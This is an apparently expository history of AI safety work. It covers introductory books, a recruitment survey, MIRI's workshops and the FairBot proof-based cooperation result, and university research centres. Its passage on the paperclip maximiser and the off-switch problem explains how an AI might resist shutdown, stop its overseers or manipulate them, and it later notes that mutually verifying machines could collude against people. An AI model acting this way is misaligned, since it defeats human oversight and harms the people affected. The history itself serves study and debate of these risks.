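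Muehlhauser wrote "So You Want to Save the World", a long post on LessWrong, for people who already accepted the argument. He told most of them to give money, since a philanthropic banker can do more good than a charity worker. For capable researchers, he listed open problems in safe designs, safe goals and strategy. He warned that he had probably stated all of them badly and that defining each problem was part of the work. As an easier summary, he recommended his unfinished online book, *Facing the Singularity*, later renamed *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. In it he described how he had come to the subject and wrote several chapters on clear thinking before turning to AI.

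Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote *Smarter Than Us* (2014) for readers with no technical background. The book opens with a contest between the Terminator and an AI whose only weapon is its intelligence, and its last chapter is titled "That's Where You Come In".

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is much longer and harder. He said in the preface that he had written it for an earlier version of himself, that he had tried but not quite managed to make it easy to read, and that many of its points were probably wrong. It begins with a fable about sparrows who decide to find a young owl to help them build their nests. One sparrow suggests learning to tame an owl first, but most of the others fly off to search. The few who stay behind soon find that taming is difficult to study without an owl to practise on.

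Tim Urban, who worked for neither institute, wrote and drew the blog Wait But Why. In January 2015 he published two long posts with stick-figure drawings, based mainly on his reading of Bostrom and Kurzweil. He illustrated the danger with the story of Turry, a robotic arm that a small company builds to produce handwritten notes and that eventually kills everyone so that it can write more of them.

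| Introduction | Main audience | Length | Central argument | What the author wanted from readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | Readers of an academic book on catastrophes | 38 pages | An AI need not resemble a human mind, and could be far more powerful | Support for a concentrated technical effort |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Academics | 26 pages | An intelligence explosion is plausible, and its outcome depends on control | Steps that make a controlled outcome likelier |
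| "So You Want to Save the World" | Possible researchers and donors | One long post | Safety depends on unsolved problems in mathematics, computing and philosophy | Research or money |
| *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | General readers online | A short online book | Careful reasoning leads to taking the risk seriously | Support for safety research |
| *Smarter Than Us* | General readers | A short book | Nobody knows how to specify human values exactly enough | Research or money |
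| *Superintelligence* | Academics and determined general readers | About 350 pages | People must solve the problem of control before the machine exists | More strategic analysis and a wider base of support |
| Urban's posts | Blog readers | Two long posts | Superintelligence may come soon and bring immortality or extinction | More thought and discussion |

### The same argument, long and short

Newcomers tend to balk at the claim that a machine with a harmless goal would compete with people for resources and resist being switched off. Bostrom explained it with the example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. In Burden et al.'s retelling, the machine can make more paperclips by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. Its overseers would try to stop this, and if they succeeded there would be fewer paperclips. The machine therefore has a reason to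 stop them first, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

Very little of this argument depends on the goal being to make paperclips. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had already proposed that machines pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, gather resources, improve their own abilities and resist changes to that goal, because each of these helps achieve nearly any goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

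Asking the machine to make only one million paperclips and then shut down does not fix the problem, because it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. It can always raise the odds that its count is right a little by counting again, and it could raise them most by turning the planet into a counting machine.

Nate Soares and colleagues later found a similar problem with an off-switch. If designers make the machine place too little value on being switched off, it resists. If they make it place too much value on this, it has a reason to make its overseers press the switch. If they make it indifferent to being switched off, it can take reckless gambles and force a shutdown whenever one goes wrong.

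In "So You Want to Save the World", Muehlhauser summarised Omohundro's argument in one sentence, listing six goals that rational machines would supposedly share, including self-protection and acquiring resources. He then asked whether the claims were true. Readers of that sentence alone learn the conclusion but not the reasons for it, so they would have no answer to someone who suggested giving the machine a smaller goal. But Muehlhauser was right to leave the question open. Burden et al. point out that the argument treats an advanced AI as a maximiser of some quantity, and that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously behave that way.

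Yudkowsky was briefer still in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He wrote that a paperclip maximiser doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms that it can use. The line is easy to remember and explains why an AI might harm people to get resources, but not why it might resist being switched off. Yudkowsky was less clear about a related claim, that a machine can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal. He compressed it into a few phrases, including "moral internalism is false". Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest too "jargony" to know whether he agreed.

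### How people received *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book got far more attention than the earlier introductions. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and the press covered it widely. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, records growing mainstream attention to AI safety in 2014, the year the book came out, and mentions Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the film *Ex Machina*.

It is hard to tell how much effect Bostrom's book had by itself, because so much else was happening at the time. Burden et al. say only that its publicity may have helped to bring in researchers and money, and progress in neural networks would have worried some people even without the book.

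AI researchers were divided. Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author on the leading textbook, endorsed the book. Andrew Ng, who was on the AAAI panel that looked into the matter in 2009, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### Did anyone join because of something they read?

The best evidence comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who worked there, wanted to know what had led people to work on the long-term future, so they could fund more of whatever had helped. They asked advisers in various fields to suggest people with especially promising careers. They invited 242 people and offered each $200, and 217 filled in the form, which Rose guesses took about three hours.

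Not all of these people worked on AI. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted them into groups that included technical AI work, AI policy, other kinds of policy, community-building and research into global priorities. Of these people, 39% had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top fifteen universities.

Respondents first named, without prompting, the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places. Rose gave each item 1 point for every respondent who said it had helped slightly, 3 for every one who said it had helped and 10 for every one who said it had helped a lot, and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance.

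Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that writing got 20–30% of the credit among the listed items, compared with 60–70% for organisations and 10–20% for groups and discussion platforms. In the unprompted answers, which also covered conversations with particular people, writing got about 15%, half as much as conversations. Still, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's works were both in the same top group as organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

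However, few respondents first encountered effective altruism or related ideas, such as existential risk, through Bostrom's writing. More did so in a school or university class (about 4%), and far more heard about them from somebody they knew. *Superintelligence* therefore probably influenced mostly people who were already curious, as one might expect of such a difficult book.

Urban's blog seems to have been better at first introductions. Rose had not thought to list it, and only a few respondents called it important, but Rose found it surprisingly effective at introducing people, some through the AI posts and others through a post about careers. *EA Survey 2022*, a poll of effective altruists, also places Wait But Why among the top three in a category of blogs through which people first found the movement, although only 34 respondents were in that category.

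The survey cannot isolate the influence of the introductions, because respondents rated each author's writings together. Yudkowsky's include the Sequences, so a respondent could have given him 10 points without having read the 2008 chapter. The survey also covers the wrong period for the earlier introductions, since Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018.

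The survey also relies on people's accounts of their own lives, and few people know what they would have done if they had missed a particular book. Rose examined 50 of the forms and found that about a fifth of those respondents had named one influence unprompted, then put a different one above it when they saw the list. Respondents also knew that a major funder would read their answers with their names attached.

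The sample's biggest weakness is that nearly everyone in it had ended up in or near the field. A student who read Yudkowsky in 2008, thought the work was nonsense and became a machine-learning researcher would not have been invited.

### Did popular writing put specialists off?

Some critics worry about enthusiasts writing for the public before there is technical work for experts to examine. The experts then get their first impression from the enthusiasts and may dismiss the whole subject, as arguably happened with nanotechnology.

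There are signs of such a reaction. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) writes that the singularity hypothesis "drew the panel's ire" when a panel of AI researchers discussed the long-term future. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, for *Scientific American*, the science journalist John Horgan gave Yudkowsky and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead as two examples of smart people whose beliefs he found preposterous. He added that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky had not gone well. Even Rose's sympathetic respondents felt negative more often about organisations and writings associated with the LessWrong rationality movement than about the others.

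There were no specialists for these introductions to address first. In 2006, Yudkowsky looked for major works on the subject and found none. He even had trouble finding a published mistake to criticise. When Hibbard objected to how the draft chapter treated his proposal to build machines that value expressions of human happiness, Yudkowsky replied by email that plenty of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but Hibbard had published his (Yudkowsky 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*).

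Thousands of AI researchers, philosophers and economists had relevant knowledge, even if they had not already studied AI catastrophes, and some of them responded when they had something suitable to respond to. *The Singularity Hypothesis*, a 2012 collection, paired chapters with replies from critics. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, and Colin Allen replied to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, which opens with the same warning as the 2008 chapter, that people conclude too early that they understand AI. Russell and Norvig cited the 2008 chapter itself in their textbook.

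The timing is also evidence against blaming the introductions for the AAAI panel's scepticism, since only Yudkowsky's chapter had come out when the panel met. Popular writing probably did lose the field some respect. But until the field produced proper lists of technical problems, the greater obstacle was probably that even an AI researcher entirely convinced by *Superintelligence* would have had trouble finding a problem to work on.

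### What newcomers read now

Since 2021, newcomers have been able to take a course in which small groups, mostly online, work through a syllabus that the AI researcher Richard Ngo first put together under the name AGI Safety Fundamentals. If conversations matter as much as Rose's respondents thought, a reading list with a weekly discussion should recruit better than a reading list alone. Newcomers can also read a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The non-profit Center for AI Safety developed it and recommends it in *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters*, a web page for readers of that book.

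Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the general public. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. In a review, Steven Adler called the book accessible and said he had learned from it even after nearly a decade in AI safety and security.

The reviewer for The Argument was less satisfied in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without much defence, that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that. Such a system would be close to the tool that Karnofsky proposed in 2012. They also assume that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer could not show that either assumption was false, but wished they had stated and defended both.

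I'd Rather Be Writing, a blog on technical writing, describes a book club that disagreed about a long fictional scenario involving an AI called Sable. Some members enjoyed it after a run of drier books, while others called it bad science fiction. The club responded better to the short, true story of Thomas Midgley, who invented both leaded petrol and Freon without realising how much harm they would do.

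Yudkowsky has almost completely changed what he wants from his readers. In 2008 he thought that people shouldn't try to win over the majority unless they were willing to devote a lifetime to it, and that funding a concentrated technical effort made more sense. He and Soares now want governments to agree on an international ban and enforce it everywhere.

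## 2012–2016: research workshops and what they produced

The Singularity Institute began looking for technical problems before Bostrom's book came out. In November 2012 Yudkowsky spent a week in Berkeley with two Google engineers, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student. They worked on how a machine could reason about its own reasoning, and they produced a theorem.

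Early in 2013 the institute reorganised around more of these week-long workshops. It gave up the Singularity Summit, passed its rationality courses to the new Center for Applied Rationality and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) wrote in its strategy for the year that it had once done three things and now did only research. Muehlhauser gave his reasons that October in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*. He thought somebody had to start making technical progress and no one else would, but his main reason was that he expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the technical work.

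Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, sped up the work by donating about $525,000 in 2013. That was roughly the institute's annual spending when Karnofsky first interviewed its staff.

### How a workshop ran

| Workshop | People | Length | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 1 week | Machines that reason about themselves | The theorem on truth and probability |
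| April 2013 | 12 | 3 weeks | Several problems at once | "Robust Cooperation", and progress on two other problems |
| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | Self-reference and uncertainty about mathematics | A proof that one way of learning mathematical facts can give some true ones a probability of zero |
| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory | New test problems, and additions to the cooperation work |
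| November 2013, in Oxford | 11 | 1 week | As in July | Ideas that the next workshop developed |
| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | As in July | Seven short technical reports |

MIRI had three aims for these workshops: to find people to hire, to introduce more researchers to its problems, and to make progress on those problems. Each 2013 workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials. At the three-week workshop in April, MIRI gathered as many people as it could to work on as many problems as possible, to see which problems they could make progress on and who was good at them. Only five of the twelve participants could stay for all three weeks.

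According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended the workshops that year, almost all of them under 30. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three were assistant professors or above. An online form brought in 227 serious applications between June and December. By the end of the year, MIRI had judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had already attended. About half of the 23 were people MIRI had barely known before. Nate Soares, a Google engineer, prepared by working through several textbooks from MIRI's online list of recommended courses. He attended the December workshop and was running the organisation less than two years later.

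The workshops can't have cost much. In 2015 MIRI ran six of them, along with a three-week summer programme and six research retreats, and moved to a larger office. Its total expenses that year, including salaries, were $1.65 million.

Most of the problems came from Yudkowsky, who had spent about a decade listing things that a designer of Friendly AI would need to do but that nobody knew how to do. The work of turning an item on this list into a question that a mathematician could tackle was slow. One paper, on machines that build their own successors, took about two months of researchers' time. For the next problem, MIRI tried a less time-consuming method. Yudkowsky wrote out his thoughts in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others turned them into clearer posts for LessWrong.

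Muehlhauser noticed that many of the problems could be stated without mentioning AI, and that he could find earlier academic work related to every one of them, so a logician could in principle help without caring about Friendly AI. But he thought that people who treated the problems as pure mathematics tended to drift to related questions that didn't help MIRI, and that those who contributed most had Friendly AI in mind. Able researchers also kept telling him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or took more effort to understand than they were willing to make.

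### Two programs that read each other's code

The best-known product of the April workshop concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard puzzle about cooperation. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does. The textbook answer is therefore that both defect, even though both would do better if they both cooperated.

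Now suppose that the players are computer programs and that each can read the other's source code before choosing. Game theorists had studied this version since the 1980s and had found that a program can cooperate safely by comparing the two source codes and cooperating only if they are identical. But two such programs defect against each other if they are written even slightly differently. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that each simulate the other never finish.

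*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, but it can also express statements about programs once each program has a code number.

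FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements. The outcome is much less obvious when FairBot meets a copy of itself, because each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Write □P for "Peano Arithmetic can prove P", and read the arrow in □P → P as "if … then". Löb's theorem is:

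If Peano Arithmetic can prove □P → P, then it can prove P.

Löb showed that Peano Arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because the principle seems acceptable for any P.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S, constructed to mean "if S has a proof, then P". Suppose S has a proof in Peano Arithmetic. Then Peano Arithmetic can also prove that S has a proof, and these two results together give a proof of P. Since P has a proof, the assumption that □P → P makes P true. This shows that if S has a proof, then P, which is what S means. The argument is therefore a proof of S, and P follows. Every step can take place inside Peano Arithmetic.

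To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". The symbol ∧ means "and".

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of B, and the second if there is a proof of A. Peano Arithmetic can confirm this from the source code, so it proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. Together these give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
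3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" also has a proof of each half: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 3 and 2 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of P. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves A ∧ B.
6. So each FairBot's search turns up a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The copies cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Under the reverse rule, where a program defects only when it can prove that its opponent will defect, the same six steps make both copies defect.

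The argument works even if the two programs look different. They can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different axioms. A real program cannot search for ever, but it gets the same result if it checks every proof up to a sufficiently large length. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, later proved a general version for programs with limited computing resources.

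FairBot has one weakness in this game. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when defecting would earn it an extra point. Near the end of the workshop Christiano devised PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it, while FairBot passes. The second proof needs axioms slightly stronger than Peano Arithmetic. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which it cannot prove about itself.

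| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy written differently | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares source codes | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Barasz and colleagues used the example of a person with a cold to defend exploiting an opponent that always cooperates, which may seem unkind. The patient could help the virus spread by going out and infecting friends. The virus could mutate into something that puts the patient in hospital, but almost certainly won't. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to help it in return.

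### What the theorem was for

Hofstadter had argued that two equally rational players should realise that they will reason alike, and should therefore cooperate. Many decision theorists disagree, but the programs in the paper at least show that his conclusion can hold in a setting where every step is exact. Advanced AI systems might one day face a similar setting, since people can copy and inspect software in ways they cannot do with each other.

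Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author who was then a postdoctoral mathematician in Wisconsin, described the result in MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), an account of how it came about, as "at least a philosophical hint" that good communication could allow cooperation without the usual costs of enforcement and punishment. He also thought it suggested that rational agents have a reason to be simple and easy to verify.

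Barasz and colleagues listed many of the result's limitations themselves. When they asked whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would now cooperate, they answered "no, not yet". The result assumes that the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even the finite versions might need impossibly long computations. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has only one outcome that both players would sensibly aim for. In a game with several, programs like FairBot still have to bargain over which one to choose, and the theorem doesn't help with that. The problem would be harder still for three programs dividing a prize by majority vote.

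Two further gaps matter for safety. The leading AI systems today are large neural networks, and hardly anyone can prove anything useful about what such a network will do, even with its full code. The derivation also holds regardless of whose interests the points represent, so two machines that can trust each other this well could just as easily cooperate at people's expense.

The paper took about two years, and its history also suggests how much a workshop can do. Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, first proved that two FairBots cooperate, in a draft he never published. LaVictoire spent 2012 trying to make one of Yudkowsky's ideas about decision theory precise, and found few people interested until he visited the San Francisco Bay Area and talked to them in person. Slepnev then found a fatal flaw in LaVictoire's attempt, and LaVictoire repaired it. At the April workshop LaVictoire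 gave a tutorial on the result. Over the next three weeks the group simplified it, Christiano invented PrudentBot, and Bárász and Herreshoff wrote software that works out what such programs do against each other. Participants in two later workshops found gaps in the draft. Apart from Yudkowsky, none of these people worked for MIRI at the time. The April workshop brought together people who had been exchanging blog posts, and they developed an existing idea into a paper.

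LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) published a shorter version through a workshop at an AI conference. A small literature has followed. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how compatible different programs of this kind are with each other, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the FairBot proof again in an appendix.

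### The same theorem as an obstacle

Löb's theorem, which helps FairBot, causes a problem for an AI that redesigns itself. Suppose the AI installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version will behave well. The new version will act on whatever it can prove, so the old version must prove that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the old version must prove □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, a system that could do this could prove every statement, including false ones. The AI could safely approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve one with even weaker axioms. MIRI called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

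The four people at the November 2012 workshop tried to get round it with probabilities. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent system rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then construct a sentence meaning "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Research Workshops* describes the group's theorem as a "loophole" in Tarski's. A system that assigns probabilities to its sentences, instead of labelling them true or false, can have beliefs about its own probabilities that are correct to within any margin, however small. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to calculate them.

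MIRI's researchers kept working on the problem for years. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used theorem-proving software to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems, each trusting the next. The chain works as long as no system in it can keep passing on the same task for ever.

### Turning visitors into researchers

First-time workshop participants in 2013 gave a median answer of 8.5 when asked how happy they were to have come, on a scale from 0 to 10. But they did less independent work afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), he concluded that newcomers needed better tutorials and more time with the problems before they could contribute much at a workshop.

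MIRI therefore held only one research workshop in 2014, for nine veterans, and put more effort into recruiting and preparing new people. It wrote a study guide and an overview of its technical agenda, and it paid the expenses of volunteers who organised their own workshops. Scott Garrabrant and some friends wanted to call theirs "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI preferred not to seem responsible for them, so it suggested MIRIx, after the independently organised TEDx talks. A MIRIx workshop could be a few friends reading papers over snacks and then going out to dinner, or several days of serious research. By early 2015 there were 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one session, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015 and began paying some of the most productive participants to do research part-time.

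In the summer of 2015, a few months after a conference in Puerto Rico had raised interest in AI safety, MIRI ran six introductory workshops. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes their purpose as easing the organisation's "talent bottleneck". Each workshop lasted three days and brought together five to seven outsiders and the same four people from MIRI. Three were on decision theory, two on uncertainty about mathematics, and one on how a machine can trust its successors.

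The summer fellows programme, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, was longer and spent more time on general thinking skills. The first, in 2015, lasted three weeks and led to one full-time and two part-time hires. The second lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, including undergraduates, assistant professors and start-up founders. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* lists four days of rationality training, two on MIRI's research, three of working on problems together, and three on other activities, such as forecasting practice.

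The workshops worked as a way of recruiting. MIRI ended 2013 with one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky. It hired Fallenstein and Soares in 2014, and LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Garrabrant in 2015. All six had attended a workshop before they joined, four of them the one in April 2013. With Soares now in management, the research team had six members at the end of 2015. By its own count, MIRI produced ten technical papers and reports in 2013 and fourteen in 2014. It had produced a lot of non-technical work before 2013, but Muehlhauser could name only three somewhat technical papers on Friendly AI from the previous twelve years.

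Some participants took what they had learned to other organizations. Christiano was at the AI company OpenAI by 2017, and Jan Leike, who attended workshops as a student in 2013 and 2015, later led alignment research there.

The workshops were less good at attracting senior scientists, so in 2016 MIRI planned to invite a few professors to spend the summer. It instead joined the Future of Humanity Institute in holding a 22-day Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI at MIRI's Berkeley offices, from 27 May to 17 June. More than 50 people came from 25 institutions, though only about 15 were present on an average day. The series included 17 talks and four workshops. The workshops covered making AI systems transparent, making their errors tolerable, telling them what people want, and designing agents that take account of their own effects on the world. The workshop on telling machines what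 people want drew the most interest. Some participants would have liked a tighter programme. The Future of Humanity Institute also records that ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford that May for a week-long workshop on controlling AI.

Stuart Russell gave the opening talk. Another speaker, Bart Selman, had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Both had become advisers to MIRI the year before they spoke.

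MIRI lists 23 workshops from November 2012 to the end of 2016, including the four at the colloquium. The direction changed toward the end, when three workshops between August and December 2016 were about safety problems that researchers could study in existing machine-learning systems.

### A funder reviews the mathematics

By then Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and wanted to know whether the research was good. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for review, four on uncertainty about mathematics and one on self-reference. The older cooperation paper was not among them. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed the work, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside the organization. Daniel Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed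 to make AI safer.

Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper the main exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the subject. It declined to make the large grant and gave $500,000 instead, partly because it was unsure of its own judgment and partly to recognise MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem.

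Among these critics, Dewey and two of the technical advisers, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, already knew the work from attending the April 2013 workshop. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. That may have been true, but it left donors with no outside test of the institute's ability, a problem Karnofsky had complained about in 2011.

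MIRI answered the charge of irrelevance by arguing that the basic concepts were still confused. Nobody could say precisely what good reasoning would be for a machine that has limited computing power and is itself part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's researchers tried to isolate parts of such questions and state them exactly. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* argues that a mathematical equation defining general intelligence would be better for safety than an impressive program that nobody understands.

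It surely would be, but engineers did not wait for the equation. Deep learning produced the powerful systems that now worry people well within the reviewers' twenty years, and companies align them, imperfectly, by training them. The reviewers were right about that. MIRI's complaint also still holds, because those companies cannot say exactly what their systems are trying to do.

### MIRI changes course

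Despite its doubts, Open Philanthropy announced in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support* (2017) that it would give a further $3.75 million over three years. It later added about $2.65 million over two years, for plans that again included summer fellows and workshops.

In 2017 MIRI also started a new line of research, most of which it kept private. In December 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed and that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it MIRI's main effort. The announcement did not cover the older mathematical programme, which Garrabrant and a few colleagues were continuing.

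In 2024 MIRI turned to policy and public communication after concluding that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. A reader who welcomed the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could do such different work. MIRI also closed the MIRIx programme that year.

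## 2005–2026: university centres and international networks of scholars

Mathematicians who enjoyed a week at one of MIRI's workshops usually went back to departments where nobody else worked on the subject. To carry on for years, they needed either an employer who would pay for the work or colleagues elsewhere who would read and criticise it. University centres tried to provide jobs, and networks tried to connect researchers with colleagues.

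### Cambridge lends its name

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who debated AI risk with Karnofsky the same year. *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, an article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, traces Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to their conversation. Tallinn told Price that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price, who became Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy that October, introduced him to Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had put Vinge and Kurzweil on the visionary fringe in 2003. The three men announced the centre in November 2012.

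In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price asked what better place there was to give these issues "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve". He admitted that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction, and part of his point was that real risks might go unstudied for purely social reasons. Gieryn had described how scientists guard the border of science, and Price hoped to move that border by getting eminent people to support work outside it. Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the statistician David Spiegelhalter soon joined the advisory board.

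The founders announced the Cambridge centre before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* (2013) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A gift from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops and grant-writing, and for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, so that he could manage the new centre while still working in Oxford. The centre's first big application, to the European Research Council for a five-year programme, reached the final round but failed. The centre's *CSER funding update* names two more private donors who helped to keep it going, one of them an effective altruist working in finance.

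The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, almost three years after the announcement. A three-year grant of $2,744,668 began a month later. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes it as support for studying dangerous technologies as a class. The early recruits included Shahar Avin, the philosopher of science Adrian Currie, and Simon Beard, who later co-wrote two histories of the field. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* page, the full-time team grew to fourteen.

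Most of the known funding for posts still covered only a few years at a time. The Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* lists £668,145 over five years towards the centre's salaries. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), a notice of a $1 million grant, says the institute's support let the centre fund a five-year post for its director, Matthew Connelly, who started that July. Tallinn had co-founded both the institute and the centre, so he was still closely connected to the funding for the centre's most senior job a decade after it was set up at Cambridge.

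The name did attract people. By 2021 the centre had held two international conferences and more than 35 workshops, and over 60 visitors had come to work there. These figures come from *Existential Risk*, a case study that the University of Cambridge's philosophers entered in the national assessment of university research. Good case studies earn British universities money, so this one is probably generous to the centre. Its best-supported claim concerns a cross-party parliamentary group on future generations. A 2018 paper by Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student, recommended the group, and researchers at the centre then helped set it up and ran its secretariat for a year. A weaker claim is that the centre inspired the Finnish government to commission a report on existential risk and diplomacy. Sandberg attributes the report to a workshop that the Finnish foreign ministry held with two Oxford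 groups. Both universities may deserve some credit, but it is hard to say how much.

The centre also gave critics somewhere to publish. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* introduced a journal issue based largely on papers from the centre's first conference. One group of contributors, writing about the Human Brain Project, called speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and a distraction from the problems of existing software. Others complained that the field concentrated on sudden disasters and neglected slow ones.

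### Two centres for AI alone

The Cambridge centre studied existential risk from AI among other subjects. In 2016 it helped to launch the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also in Cambridge, which studies AI's near-term and long-term effects and had Price as its academic director. The Leverhulme Trust, a large British research charity with no particular connection to effective altruism, gave £10 million over ten years. This was much more useful than a three-year project grant because a researcher could plan a career around it.

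Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in the same year, with about $5.6 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. Russell was already respected in the field as co-author of the standard AI textbook. Berkeley added doctoral training in computer science, which Cambridge's philosophers and MIRI's workshops could not offer. A student there could write a thesis on how machines should learn what people want, supervised by an authority on AI, and then apply for ordinary jobs in the field. Dylan Hadfield-Menell did so and became a professor at MIT.

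### Oxford closes its institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened before all of these centres, in 2005, as a three-year project. It had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that the Oxford school endowed by the computing entrepreneur James Martin provided £2.5 million up to 2014, and that Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and the institute left a large part of it unspent.

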